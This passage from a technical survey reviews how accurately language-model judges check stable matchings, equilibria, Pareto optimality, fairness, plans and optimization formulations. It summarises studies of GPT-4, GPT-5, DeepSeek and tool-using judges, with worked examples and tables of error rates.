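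Repairing a matching was no easier. The researchers gave the models the matchings with one blocking pair and asked for a stable version, which a single swap would have produced in every case. In the largest markets, the complete matchings that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned had about 21% of agents in blocking pairs, compared with 2% before the repair. For o3-mini the figure was 44%. So when one of these judges correctly calls a matching unstable, that is no reason to trust the correction it suggests.

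Fine-tuning on worked examples of the Gale–Shapley algorithm helped QwQ-32B only in smaller markets. The fine-tuned model found stable matchings in every market with 10 or 20 agents per side but in none with 50, although the training examples included markets of that size.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are much stronger, so the error rates are out of date. The difference between obvious and near-miss violations is more likely to last, because it comes from the task. A judge can reject a matching with many blocking pairs after testing a few pairs, but it has to test nearly all of them to find a lone blocking pair.

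### Judging, computing and playing an equilibrium

In most game-theory tests, language models have to find one player's best reply to the others, work out an equilibrium from scratch, or play well against an opponent. The results are only indirect evidence about judging, because the models don't have to assess a given set of strategies.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models with multiple-choice questions on 49 elements of rational decision-making. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did worse than random guessing at choosing the best reply to a known move. In a sample question for this task, a company must decide whether to spend on marketing when its only competitor has decided not to. It earns 10 if it spends and 3 if it doesn't. In a two-player equilibrium, each player's move is a best reply to the other's, so a model that can't identify best replies can't reliably judge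 equilibria.

The same models did better on questions about equilibrium than on repeatedly eliminating moves that are never a best reply, a skill that Raman and colleagues had treated as a prerequisite for those questions. They concluded that their equilibrium questions included too few games that required this skill. A model can evidently pick the right equilibrium from a list without going through the steps needed to check it.

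One of their sample questions does ask for a verdict, and it shows how delicate such verdicts can be. Two players choose High (H) or Low (L) in every round, forever. Each gets 4 if both choose High and 3 if both choose Low. If they differ, the one who chose Low gets 6 and the other gets 2. A payoff one round later is worth 0.8 times as much. The question is whether the strategy "Play H until the other player plays L, then play L forever" can sustain High by both players as a subgame perfect equilibrium. This means that the strategies form an equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories they would never produce.

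The two strategies are a Nash equilibrium by the usual calculation. Choosing High forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. A player who switches to Low gets 6 once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 6 + 0.8 × 3/(1 − 0.8) = 18, so no player gains by switching.

But suppose Ann does play Low in the first round while Bob plays High. Bob then plays Low from the second round on. Under her strategy, Ann plays High in the second round, because Bob hasn't played Low yet. She gets 2, but would get 3 by playing Low. Her strategy is not a best reply after this history, so on a literal reading the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. It would be if each player also switched to Low after their own deviation, which is how textbooks usually define the strategy. If the answer key is "yes", it is correct only for the textbook version, and a judge that correctly answers the question as written would be marked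 wrong.

A model may also remember the answers to games such as the prisoner's dilemma, which appear with their solutions in many textbooks. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that performs well on famous games. The model had to give a strategy for each player in new, unnamed zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, using tables of random payoffs. At least one of its four attempts was good enough in 34% of games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. When it was shown solved examples first, its score on two-move games fell to 10%.

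The games' names probably explain only part of the difference, because famous games often require only choosing a move, while many random games require exact probabilities. The result also comes from one small model. Still, a judge tested only on famous games may do much worse on the payoffs of an actual negotiation.

Here too, a program did the judging. It measured each answer's exploitability, which is the total amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. Exploitability is zero exactly when the strategies are an equilibrium. The researchers divided it by twice the range of the payoffs and counted anything under 0.10 as a success, so an answer could pass without being an equilibrium. Take this game, which shows the payoffs to Row:

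| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

If both players choose each move half the time, Row gets 0.25 on average. Row would get 0.5 by always playing Top, and Column would hold Row to 0 by always playing Right. Each player can gain 0.25, so the exploitability is 0.5. The payoffs range from −1 to 2, so the scaled value is 0.5/6, or about 0.08. This is under the threshold and counts as a success, although both players would gain by switching. A graded measure is useful for training and for comparing models, but a judge that passes everything under the threshold applies a looser standard than the definition of an equilibrium.

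When Nie and colleagues trained the model on solved games with two or three moves, its success on five-move games rose from 2% to 61%. They also hid three-move games inside twelve-move tables by adding moves that were never worth playing. The trained model solved about 95% of these but only 7% of games in which all twelve moves mattered. The main obstacle was therefore the number of relevant moves, not the length of the table.

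Newer models are far better at playing games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generates new two-player card games with betting and hidden information, which no model could have memorised. The researchers computed exact equilibria for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. Over 1,080 matches, the five strongest models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose a best possible move against the equilibrium strategy in 99.1% of its decisions.

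Breaking even doesn't show that a model is playing an equilibrium strategy. Someone who always plays rock will break even at rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random, but will lose to anyone who notices the habit. The models typically didn't randomise as an equilibrium requires either, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. In these games the weakness was minor, and an opponent who exploited it would gain about 0.06 chips per deal against the best models.

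Another experiment by the same researchers comes closer to judging, because finding the best reply to a known strategy is the main step in refuting a false equilibrium. They gave models the complete written strategy of a programmed opponent in five solved games, and scored the models' play from 0 for the worst possible reply to 1 for the best. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01, and sampling error can explain why these scores exceed 1. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.53. The best models of 2026 can evidently find the best reply in games where GPT-4 Turbo would have failed.

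It is reasonable to expect these models to judge equilibria much better than the models of 2024 did, but none of these experiments directly measures how often a judge is right when it calls a given set of strategies an equilibrium. Playing well is easier than judging, because a player only needs a good move in the situations that come up, while a judge has to consider every situation for both players and recognise when no better reply exists.

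### Pareto optimality

There is even less direct evidence on Pareto optimality. In a sample question from Raman and colleagues, 100 voters in a community prefer proposal M to proposal U, but U is the final decision. The task is to say whether this satisfies Pareto efficiency. One comparison is enough to show that it doesn't, because the question includes the better alternative. A judge of a real deal usually has to find that alternative itself.

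A follow-up, *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025), covered ordinary markets, in which nobody is big enough to influence prices. It included questions on the first welfare theorem, according to which a market where prices balance supply and demand reaches a Pareto efficient outcome under standard conditions, and on a companion theorem. Accuracy differed between questions about consumer goods and questions about technology by 66 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 48 for Claude 3 Haiku and 28 for GPT-4o mini. The theorems are the same for both subjects, so the models were responding to the wording. The researchers suggest that familiar goods led the models to treat the question as an economics exercise, whereas a technology setting led them to equivocate as if it were a real-life dilemma. A judge of actual business deals would more often face text that resembles a real-life dilemma.

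The same study also bears on the hardest part of the task, which is ruling out every alternative. The researchers replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct" and made this the right answer in a quarter of cases. When it was right, OpenAI's o1-preview chose it 78% of the time, GPT-4o 70%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% and Claude 3 Haiku 5%. The rest of the time the models accepted a wrong answer, although there were only three to rule out. They were better at picking the best of several options. On questions about maximizing profit, every correct answer that the researchers examined from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from trying the listed options one by one and keeping the best. This method requires a list of options, which a judge of Pareto optimality rarely has.

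Researchers tend to compute whether a negotiated deal is efficient. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks in which AI buyers and sellers negotiate over products, rides, meals and apartments. Each side has private values for the terms of the contract. A parser extracts the agreed contract from the conversation, and a program compares its total value to both sides with the highest total possible.

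For example, suppose an apartment is worth 1,000 to a tenant and costs the landlord 700 to provide. The lease can run for 6 to 24 months. Each month of commitment costs the tenant 5 and is worth 12 to the landlord. Parking is worth 60 to the tenant and costs the landlord 40. The price cancels out of the total, because whatever one side pays the other receives. The program can then choose the best value of each remaining term separately. Each month adds 7 to the total, so the lease should be as long as possible, and parking adds 20. The highest possible total is

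300 + 7 × 24 + 20 = 488.

A 12-month lease with parking gives the two sides a total of only 404, so it isn't Pareto optimal at any price. If they extend it to 24 months and lower the price by 100, the tenant is better off by 40 and the landlord by 44.

When two sides can pay each other any amount, checking whether a deal is Pareto optimal takes much less work than checking an allocation of indivisible items without payments, where a program may have to search an enormous number of alternatives. With payments, the two sides can share any increase in total value so that both gain, so a deal is Pareto optimal exactly when its total value is as high as possible. A language model that had both sets of values could check this in a few lines of arithmetic. Without payments, a deal can be Pareto optimal even if its total value is low, so a judge that applied the same rule would wrongly reject some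 Pareto optimal deals.

A judge that sees only the conversation has a harder problem, because the parties' values are hidden. The general impression a negotiation makes is also a poor guide to its efficiency. The AI agents in AgenticPay wrote fluently and reached agreement at high rates, but the strongest agent, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on the main measure, which rewards deals with a high total value. Liu and colleagues found that the agents often failed to discover what the other side cared about and settled for contracts that could have been better for both sides. Such a conversation can end with both parties satisfied and show no sign that they missed a better deal.

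### Fairness

"Fair" has several formal definitions, and an outcome can meet one and fail another. Besides envy-freeness, there is proportionality, which requires that each of *n* people receive at least 1/*n* of the total value, as they see it. Weaker versions exist for cases where no allocation of indivisible items meets these standards. For example, envy-freeness up to one good allows envy that would disappear if a single item were removed from the other person's bundle.

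In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied which of these ideas language models apply when nobody specifies one. They placed each model in the position of one of four people dividing ten items, and compared its answers with those of 150 human participants in the same scenarios. In an example prompt, a pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. The other three pirates share the rest, but the prompt doesn't specify how. The question is, "Do you find your share acceptable?"

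The pirate's share is worth $73 to him, which meets the proportional standard of $59, a quarter of $236. Whether he has reason to envy anyone depends on how the other three divided the remaining items, which is unknown. He values those items at $163, so an even split would give each of the others about $54 and leave him no reason for envy. But one of them might hold the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which he values at $101. A judge could therefore correctly answer "yes" for proportionality but would have to answer "unknown" for envy-freeness, and it is unclear which standard "acceptable" refers to.

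The models agreed with the human participants on 55% to 67% of yes-or-no answers about whether an allocation was fair, and the more advanced models agreed no more often than the small ones. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy here, because the question has no correct answer. The models were generally stricter than people. They were much more likely to call an allocation fair if it was envy-free or proportional than if it met only one of the weaker standards, whereas people judged allocations that met some of the weaker standards about equally fair.

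The more important finding for formal checking is that the models' criterion depended on the question. Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of three models. When a model saw only its own bundle, it mostly reasoned about proportional shares. When it saw all the bundles, it reasoned about proportionality or envy if asked whether its share was acceptable, and about its own gain if offered a swap. The exception was envy-free allocations, for which the models reasoned about envy however the question was worded. Two people who ask a judge in different words whether the same allocation is fair may therefore get verdicts based on different criteria, and a yes-or-no answer would not show the difference.

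One remedy is to put the exact definition in the prompt, along with all the data it requires. For envy-freeness, that means every bundle and every person's values. But this doesn't guarantee that the model will use the definition. Some questions in *STEER-ME* asked for the cheapest way for a consumer to reach a given level of satisfaction. In about half of its wrong answers, GPT-4o had correctly solved the more familiar textbook problem of getting the most satisfaction from a given budget. Raman and colleagues call such answers near misses and warn that they can look right at first. A judge that makes this mistake will give a well-argued verdict on the wrong criterion, so readers of its explanation should first check which definition it applied.

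## How accurately do judges check constraints, plans and optimal solutions?

Judges' mistakes on colourings and plans come mostly from the checking itself. There is less room to choose the wrong definition than when judging fairness, because two linked points either share a colour or they don't, and an action is either possible or impossible when its turn comes.

The most detailed record of such mistakes is now history. Researchers at Arizona State University tested GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, giving it all the data and rules and comparing its verdicts with a program's. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, started with graph colouring. They generated 100 small graphs with an average of 24 links, and asked GPT-4 to verify five colourings of each:

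- a correct one, with no clashes and as few colours as possible
- the same colouring with one point changed to a neighbour's colour
- one with no clashes but an unnecessary extra colour
- a random one
- one that GPT-4 had produced itself

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) added two tasks. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, as in 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, and can only lift a block with nothing on top. Some of the invalid Blocksworld plans contained an impossible action, others never reached the goal, and others were random. The standard prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

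| Task | Kind of answer | GPT-4's wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Correct | 98% rejected |
| | All incorrect kinds together | 7% accepted |
| Game of 24 | Correct | 21% rejected |
| | One number wrong | 17% accepted |
| | One operation wrong | 8% accepted |
| | Random | 5% accepted |
| Blocksworld | Correct | 22% rejected |
| | Impossible action | 30% accepted |
| | Goal not reached | 2% accepted |
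| | Random | 0% accepted |
| | GPT-4's own valid plans | 4% rejected |
| | GPT-4's own invalid plans | 38% accepted |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 30 of the 500 colourings, and only 5 of those were correct. Its accuracy was 72%, below the 76% it would have got by always answering "incorrect", and its balanced accuracy was about 49%. It usually justified a rejection by inventing a link between two points of the same colour. Of its 100 responses to correct colourings, 98 contained an invented link or colour, compared with 34 of its 100 responses to random colourings, where there were about seven real clashes to find.

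The Blocksworld totals in the 2024 paper are inconsistent. It reports an accuracy of 72%, but the 64 false acceptances and 24 false rejections it lists among 500 plans imply 82%, and its results for each kind of plan imply 85%. The differences between kinds of plan are too large for these inconsistencies to explain. GPT-4 was good at rejecting random plans and much worse at catching a single impossible action in an otherwise sensible plan.

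GPT-4 was worst at catching its own mistakes. It accepted 38% of its own invalid plans but only 11% of those the researchers constructed. The Game of 24 results show the same pattern. If all the altered and random expressions were wrong, the published totals imply that GPT-4 accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions (35%), compared with 10% of the others. A model's own wrong answers are probably more plausible than constructed ones, which would make them harder for any judge to catch. But leniency towards a model's own family may also contribute, since Lu and colleagues found that this leniency was greater in models that were better at solving problems.

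### Right verdict, wrong reason

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 also had to explain each rejection by naming either the first impossible action and its unmet conditions, or the goals the plan failed to achieve. A program checked these explanations.

| Kind of plan | Called invalid | True fault named |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible action | 70 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Goal not reached | 98 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Random | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
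| GPT-4's own, with an impossible action | 25 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

GPT-4 could correctly reject a plan but give the wrong reason, and an agent that tries to repair its plan from such an explanation will fix the wrong step. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 also sometimes did the arithmetic correctly but gave the wrong verdict. It calculated the value of correct expressions as 24 in 81.6% of cases but called only 79.1% of them correct.

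### What happened when GPT-4 replaced a sound verifier

The same researchers tested a loop in which GPT-4 proposed an answer, a judge criticised it, and GPT-4 tried again, until the judge accepted an answer or 15 rounds had passed. The judge was either GPT-4 itself or a program that always gave the right verdict (a sound verifier). For comparison, they had GPT-4 answer the same question 15 times without feedback and let the program pick out any correct answer. The table shows the share of 100 problems solved.

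| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | 15 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |

Performance on graph colouring collapsed because the judge rejected correct answers. In the 2023 version of the experiment, GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the 100 graphs, but as judge it recognised none of them. It kept asking for changes, and only one problem ended with a correct colouring, because the last attempt happened to be correct.

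In Blocksworld, the problem was that the judge accepted invalid plans. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found that the loop ended with 45 invalid plans, of which GPT-4 had accepted 38 (84%). This rate is much higher than the rate for any kind of plan in the table above, because the loop stops at the first plan the judge accepts. If a judge accepts 38% of invalid plans and its errors are independent, it has a 76% chance of accepting at least one of three. The same effect should occur whenever an agent can resubmit until a judge approves.

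The details of the criticism made little difference. On graph colouring, a program that only reported that an answer was wrong worked as well as one that listed every clash, and 15 attempts without any feedback worked as well as either. The program mainly provided a reliable signal of when to stop. These results led the group to promote LLM-Modulo, a design in which language models propose answers and programs check them.

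GPT-4 checked Game of 24 answers much more accurately when asked to reason step by step before its verdict. False acceptances fell from 10.4% to 0.2% and false rejections from 20.7% to 4.3%, though GPT-4 produced 17 times as much output. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on other tasks. GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct colourings, and in Blocksworld it accepted fewer invalid plans but rejected more valid ones.

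### Later models on plans

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results from the same kind of loop. Their prompt gave the judge each action's preconditions and effects, and told it to check each action in order and write down the resulting state. With this prompt, self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques, Gemini's success rate came very close to its rate with a perfect verifier.

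These are success rates for the whole loop, so they don't give the judge's error rates directly. But 89% of the final plans were valid, so the judge can't often have stopped at an invalid one. The method didn't help a smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, on Blocksworld, and it raised Gemini's success rate only from 18.9% to 32.8% on a harder delivery task with up to eight packages.

*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of using GPT-4o and GPT-5 to decide whether plans from PlanBench, a public planning benchmark, were valid. In the first, the language model gave a verdict itself. In the second, it translated the plan into a formal model, which a program called NuSMV then checked.

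The translation has a variable for each fact, such as whether one block is on another. It sets the starting values and turns each action into a rule that changes the variables only if the action's preconditions hold. The goal becomes a temporal logic formula, which holds if all the goal facts are eventually true at the same time. NuSMV then does model checking, which means it searches for a run of the model that violates the formula.

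| Model | Method | Unknown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct verdict | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | Model checking | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5, low effort | Direct verdict | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5, low effort | Model checking | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% |

Precision is the share of plans judged valid that were valid, and recall is the share of valid plans that were judged valid. When GPT-4o gave direct verdicts, it failed to recognise almost a third of the valid plans, but its figures imply that it accepted only about 3% of the invalid ones. GPT-5's percentages imply that, with its reasoning effort set to low, it wrongly accepted about one plan and wrongly rejected about one out of roughly 490.

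When a translation had errors that prevented NuSMV from running it, Ramani and colleagues recorded the result as "unknown" and left it out of the other columns. This makes model checking look more accurate. If every unknown counts as a failure, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls from 96% to 89%, and GPT-4o's from 52% to 34%.

The direct verdict was better for both models, and about three times as fast for GPT-5. NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translation, which the same language model produced. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. A program that works from the original structured data avoids this problem because it needs no translation. VAL, the standard plan validator, is one such program, and the Arizona researchers used it as their sound verifier.

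GPT-5's result overturns the claim that language models can't verify plans, at least for short plans. But the judges only had to answer "valid" or "invalid", so the study doesn't show whether GPT-5 could identify the true fault in a plan, which GPT-4 had failed to do. Real plans can also be far longer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that software tasks may take hundreds of actions, and that none of the studies it covers demonstrated model checking at that scale. Direct verdicts from judges haven't been demonstrated on plans that long either. And agents are getting better at planning (a 2025 paper is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*), so the invalid plans that judges see will increasingly be nearly correct.

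### Feasible and optimal are different verdicts

A valid plan reaches the goal but can still waste steps. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) adds a weaker category, the sound plan, which an agent can carry out whether or not it reaches the goal. In other optimization problems, the counterpart of a valid plan is a feasible solution, which meets every constraint. Showing that a solution is feasible takes different evidence from showing that it is optimal.

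| Verdict | What refutes it | What confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | One broken constraint | A check of every constraint |
| Optimal | A broken constraint, or one better feasible solution | Feasibility, plus proof that no feasible solution has a better value |

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of a conference schedule in which a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Those two entries prove that the schedule is infeasible. If a schedule has no clashes but uses more rooms than necessary, the judge can't prove that from two entries and has to find a schedule that needs fewer rooms. To confirm that the number of rooms is the lowest possible, the judge needs a lower bound, such as a moment when that many sessions have to run at once.

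Researchers therefore use separate programs to check plans. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL carries out the plan step by step and reports the first action whose preconditions fail. The planner Fast Downward then finds the length of the shortest possible plan. Because it never overestimates the remaining steps, the plan it returns is guaranteed to be the shortest. A plan counts as optimal if it is valid and has that length.

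Language models often produce solutions that are feasible but not optimal. *ConstraintBench* (2026) asked six frontier models to solve 200 optimization problems directly, and used an exact solver to find the true optimum. On facility location, which involves choosing sites to serve customers, 85% of the solutions were feasible and none were optimal. The median gap to the optimum was 9.4%. A judge that checked every constraint and then took a sensible-looking cost as a sign of optimality would wrongly accept most of these solutions as optimal.

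Comparing values without checking feasibility is just as risky. The bakery from the discussion of certificates can bake at most four things a day, including at most three loaves. Its best plan earns 11. A plan for five loaves would earn 15 but break both limits.

A solver's report that a solution is optimal applies only to the formulation the solver received, so it isn't enough either. If someone leaves out the limit on loaves, the solver will correctly prove that four loaves, worth 12, are optimal for the wrong problem. For this reason, the checker in *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026) ignores the solver's reported status and recomputes each schedule's feasibility and value from the original data.

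### Tests that can prove a formulation wrong

Language models now write such formulations from plain descriptions, and usually nobody has a correct version to compare them with. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, developed tests that don't need one. The tests change a number from the description, solve the problem again, and check whether the optimum responds as it must.

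In the bakery's case, the correct formulation is a small linear program, with *L* for loaves and *C* for cakes:

maximize 3*L* + 2*C*, subject to *L* + *C* ≤ 4, *L* ≤ 3, and *L*, *C* ≥ 0.

Suppose a language model writes *L* = 3 instead of *L* ≤ 3. The solver still returns three loaves and one cake, worth 11, so comparing this with the right answer doesn't reveal the error. Raising the loaf limit from 3 to 5 does. A higher limit can't make the bakery worse off, because every earlier plan is still allowed, and in the correct program the optimum rises to 12. The faulty program now requires exactly five loaves when there is only room for four, so it has no solution. This proves that the formulation is wrong and shows that it mishandles the loaf limit.

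Other tests follow the same logic. Raising the profit on a loaf must not lower the best total profit. In a cost-minimization problem, making one option prohibitively expensive must have the same effect as removing it. Swapping all the numbers for two interchangeable products must not change the optimum. A correct formulation passes all of these tests, provided that they assign the right role to each number, such as a limit, a requirement or a price.

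Passing proves much less. A formulation that doubles both profits passes every test, but this is harmless because the best plan stays the same. Leaving out the loaf limit is more serious, and changing that limit then has no effect on the optimum. But the optimum might not change in a correct formulation either, for example if the limit were ten loaves and the bakery could only bake four things. An unchanged optimum therefore doesn't prove an error. A cruder tester that treats it as proof flagged 54.9% of 326 correct formulations, while the battery, which doesn't, flagged none.

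The battery avoids false alarms but, as a result, misses many errors. Li and Hai made 6,947 variants of the correct formulations, each with one change. With a full reference formulation to show which responses were certain, the battery caught 44.5% of the variants. Without one, it caught 29.2%, and none of the missing constraints. It did catch 40% of the faulty formulations that happened to give the right optimum, which an answer key could not have exposed.

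### A judge against the battery

Li and Hai then compared the battery with DeepSeek-V4-flash, which read each problem and a candidate formulation and judged whether the formulation was correct. The 5,769 candidates came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Only about a third gave the right answer according to the benchmarks' labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

The judge flagged 96.5% of the candidates with wrong answers (its recall), but also 35.6% of those with right answers. Of the candidates it flagged, 84.0% had wrong answers (its precision). The precision was high mainly because wrong answers were common. If only a tenth of the candidates had been wrong and the judge had kept the same error rates, its precision would have been about 23%.

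The standard battery wrongly flagged 16.1% of the candidates with right answers, and a more cautious version flagged 7.2%. Both caught a far smaller share of the candidates with wrong answers than the judge did. The published counts imply that the standard battery caught only about 20% of them.

The battery raised false alarms in this experiment even though it was designed to have none. That guarantee depends on identifying each number's role correctly, and here a language model extracted the roles from the text. If the model labels a cost per item as a requirement, the battery tests the formulation against a rule that doesn't apply. The cautious version skips a test when the label conflicts with how the candidate uses the number.

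Some of the flags were correct, since a wrong formulation can still give the right answer. Li and Hai reviewed 155 candidates that the standard battery had flagged on one benchmark and found real defects in 23% of them. They report no such review for the judge, so an unknown share of the flags behind its 35.6% may also be correct.

A smaller test used formulations whose faults were known in advance, 132 of them altered and 60 correct.

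| Checker | Altered formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 87% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, one verdict | 92% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash judge, majority of five | 93% | 12% |
| Battery | 48% | 0% |

The battery flagged none of the 60 correct formulations because Li and Hai chose them from those that had passed it. Of the altered formulations, 24 contained changes that no such battery can detect. Most of the judge's false accusations were that a formulation allowed fractional quantities, although the reference formulation allowed them too. If the quantities are vans, the judge's reading is arguably more sensible. The disagreement is therefore about the specification, and more careful reasoning by the judge would not settle it.

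A judge that reports errors too often can still help choose between candidates, which is an easier task than certifying a single candidate as correct. When Li and Hai used DeepSeek-V4-flash to help select one of eight formulations per problem on one benchmark, the selected formulation was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 39.3% for choosing the most common answer. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), which uses language models to check a formulation's structure and solution, also reports an improvement of more than 20% in accuracy.

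### Schedules and numerical limits in 2026

Few studies directly test 2026's strongest models as judges of complete schedules. The closest is *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026), which examines programs that language models write to simulate workflows, factories and IT operations. Users ask these programs what-if questions, such as when a case would finish if one technician were away from 8:00 to 12:00, and a judge decides whether to trust each answer.

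One program simulated loan applications in which every applicant had taken exactly one day to complete a form. It reproduced the records perfectly, but only because it assumed one day for everyone. When the input was changed so that an applicant finished in one second, the program's result was a day late. A judge that checks a schedule against past records can't detect this error, because the completion time is the same in every record.

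Programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers, and 207 of them passed a check against past records. Tests aimed at the particular change in each question accepted only 5 wrong answers, while accepting 80% of all answers. Judges built on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, accepted more wrong answers than these tests when both accepted the same share of answers. Stronger judges tied with the tests, but only on small samples, so it is too early to say they are as reliable.

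Language model judges can fail even at simple comparisons of numbers. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) gave judges and a program the same evidence about numerical claims in research, with deliberate faults in most cases. Neither the judges nor the program raised a false alarm on the 19 valid cases, but the judges missed faults that the program caught. Whenever a judge's first verdict differed from the program's, the program was right. One response accepted 84.75 where the claim required 84.77, although the difference was outside the permitted tolerance. Another identified the mismatch between 10.9 and 11.0 as the fault, when the actual fault was the mismatch between 29.8 and 30.8. GPT-4 had similarly blamed the wrong steps in Blocksworld.

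The comparison between judges and programs is less clear when the numbers are embedded in prose. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) checked written proposals against limits on quantities such as budget and duration. A judge marked 3.9% of the checks as not satisfied, while a program flagged only 0.5%. The program agreed with human raters on 94.2% of a sample, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.16, which means the agreement was only slightly better than chance given how rare violations were. The program had to find the right number in the text before checking it, so a misreading could make its verdict wrong.

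## Do longer reasoning and code execution close the gap?

On small problems, longer reasoning has already closed much of the gap. Models trained to reason judged matchings far better than models without that training, and GPT-5 misjudged only about two of 490 short plans. But verbal checking takes more steps as the number of cases grows, and any step can go wrong. Running code replaces most of those steps, though the judge can make new errors when writing the program.

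### How a tool-using judge works

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. A user asked for a letter to a friend in English, entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. Qwen3-8B, judging two responses by verbal reasoning, counted 23 O's in the first and 20 in the second. It then chose the second on the grounds that it had more.

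The researchers' own judge, TIR-Judge, could run code. It worked as follows:

1. It read the criterion and listed two things to check, the capitals and the number of O's.
2. It wrote a few lines of Python to count the O's and compare each letter with an all-capitals copy of itself.
3. A separate interpreter ran the code and returned the results: 58 O's and all capitals for the first letter, 60 O's but not all capitals for the second.
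4. It interpreted these results. Only the first letter met both requirements.
5. It gave its verdict for the first letter.

If the code crashes or leaves a question open, the judge can write more code before its verdict.

Only the third step is guaranteed to be free of the language model's mistakes. In the second step, the code counted only capital O's, although part of the second letter was in lower case. This made no difference because there were 60 capitals, but it would have if there had been 39 capitals and one lower-case o.

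The fourth step can fail too. Suppose a judge checks whether a division of 20 items among three people is Pareto optimal by running a program that loops through all 3.5 billion allocations. At a million allocations a second, this takes almost an hour. With a one-minute limit, the program checks less than 2% of them, and the judge may wrongly accept the division because the program found nothing better in that time.

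### Teaching a judge to use code

Access to an interpreter barely helps a small model that hasn't learned to use it. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two responses, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, words only | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
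| Short programming tasks (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| More varied instructions (IFBench) | 61.3% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| Harder programming (CodeJudgeBench) | 60.8% | 54.9% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench | 67.5% | 65.9% | 72.0% |
| RewardBench | 87.0% | 86.2% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 77.9% | 77.3% | 83.7% |

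Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's more successful attempts more likely in future. They used about 26,000 examples from mathematics, programming, instruction following, general reasoning, helpfulness and safety. The judge made eight attempts at each, and each attempt earned the reward

*R* = *c* × (0.1 + 0.9*g*).

Here *c* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *g* is 1 if the answer has the required format and the judge ran code at most three times, with no errors, and 0 otherwise. On helpfulness and safety questions, *g* is 1 only if the judge used no code, which teaches the judge when code is unnecessary.

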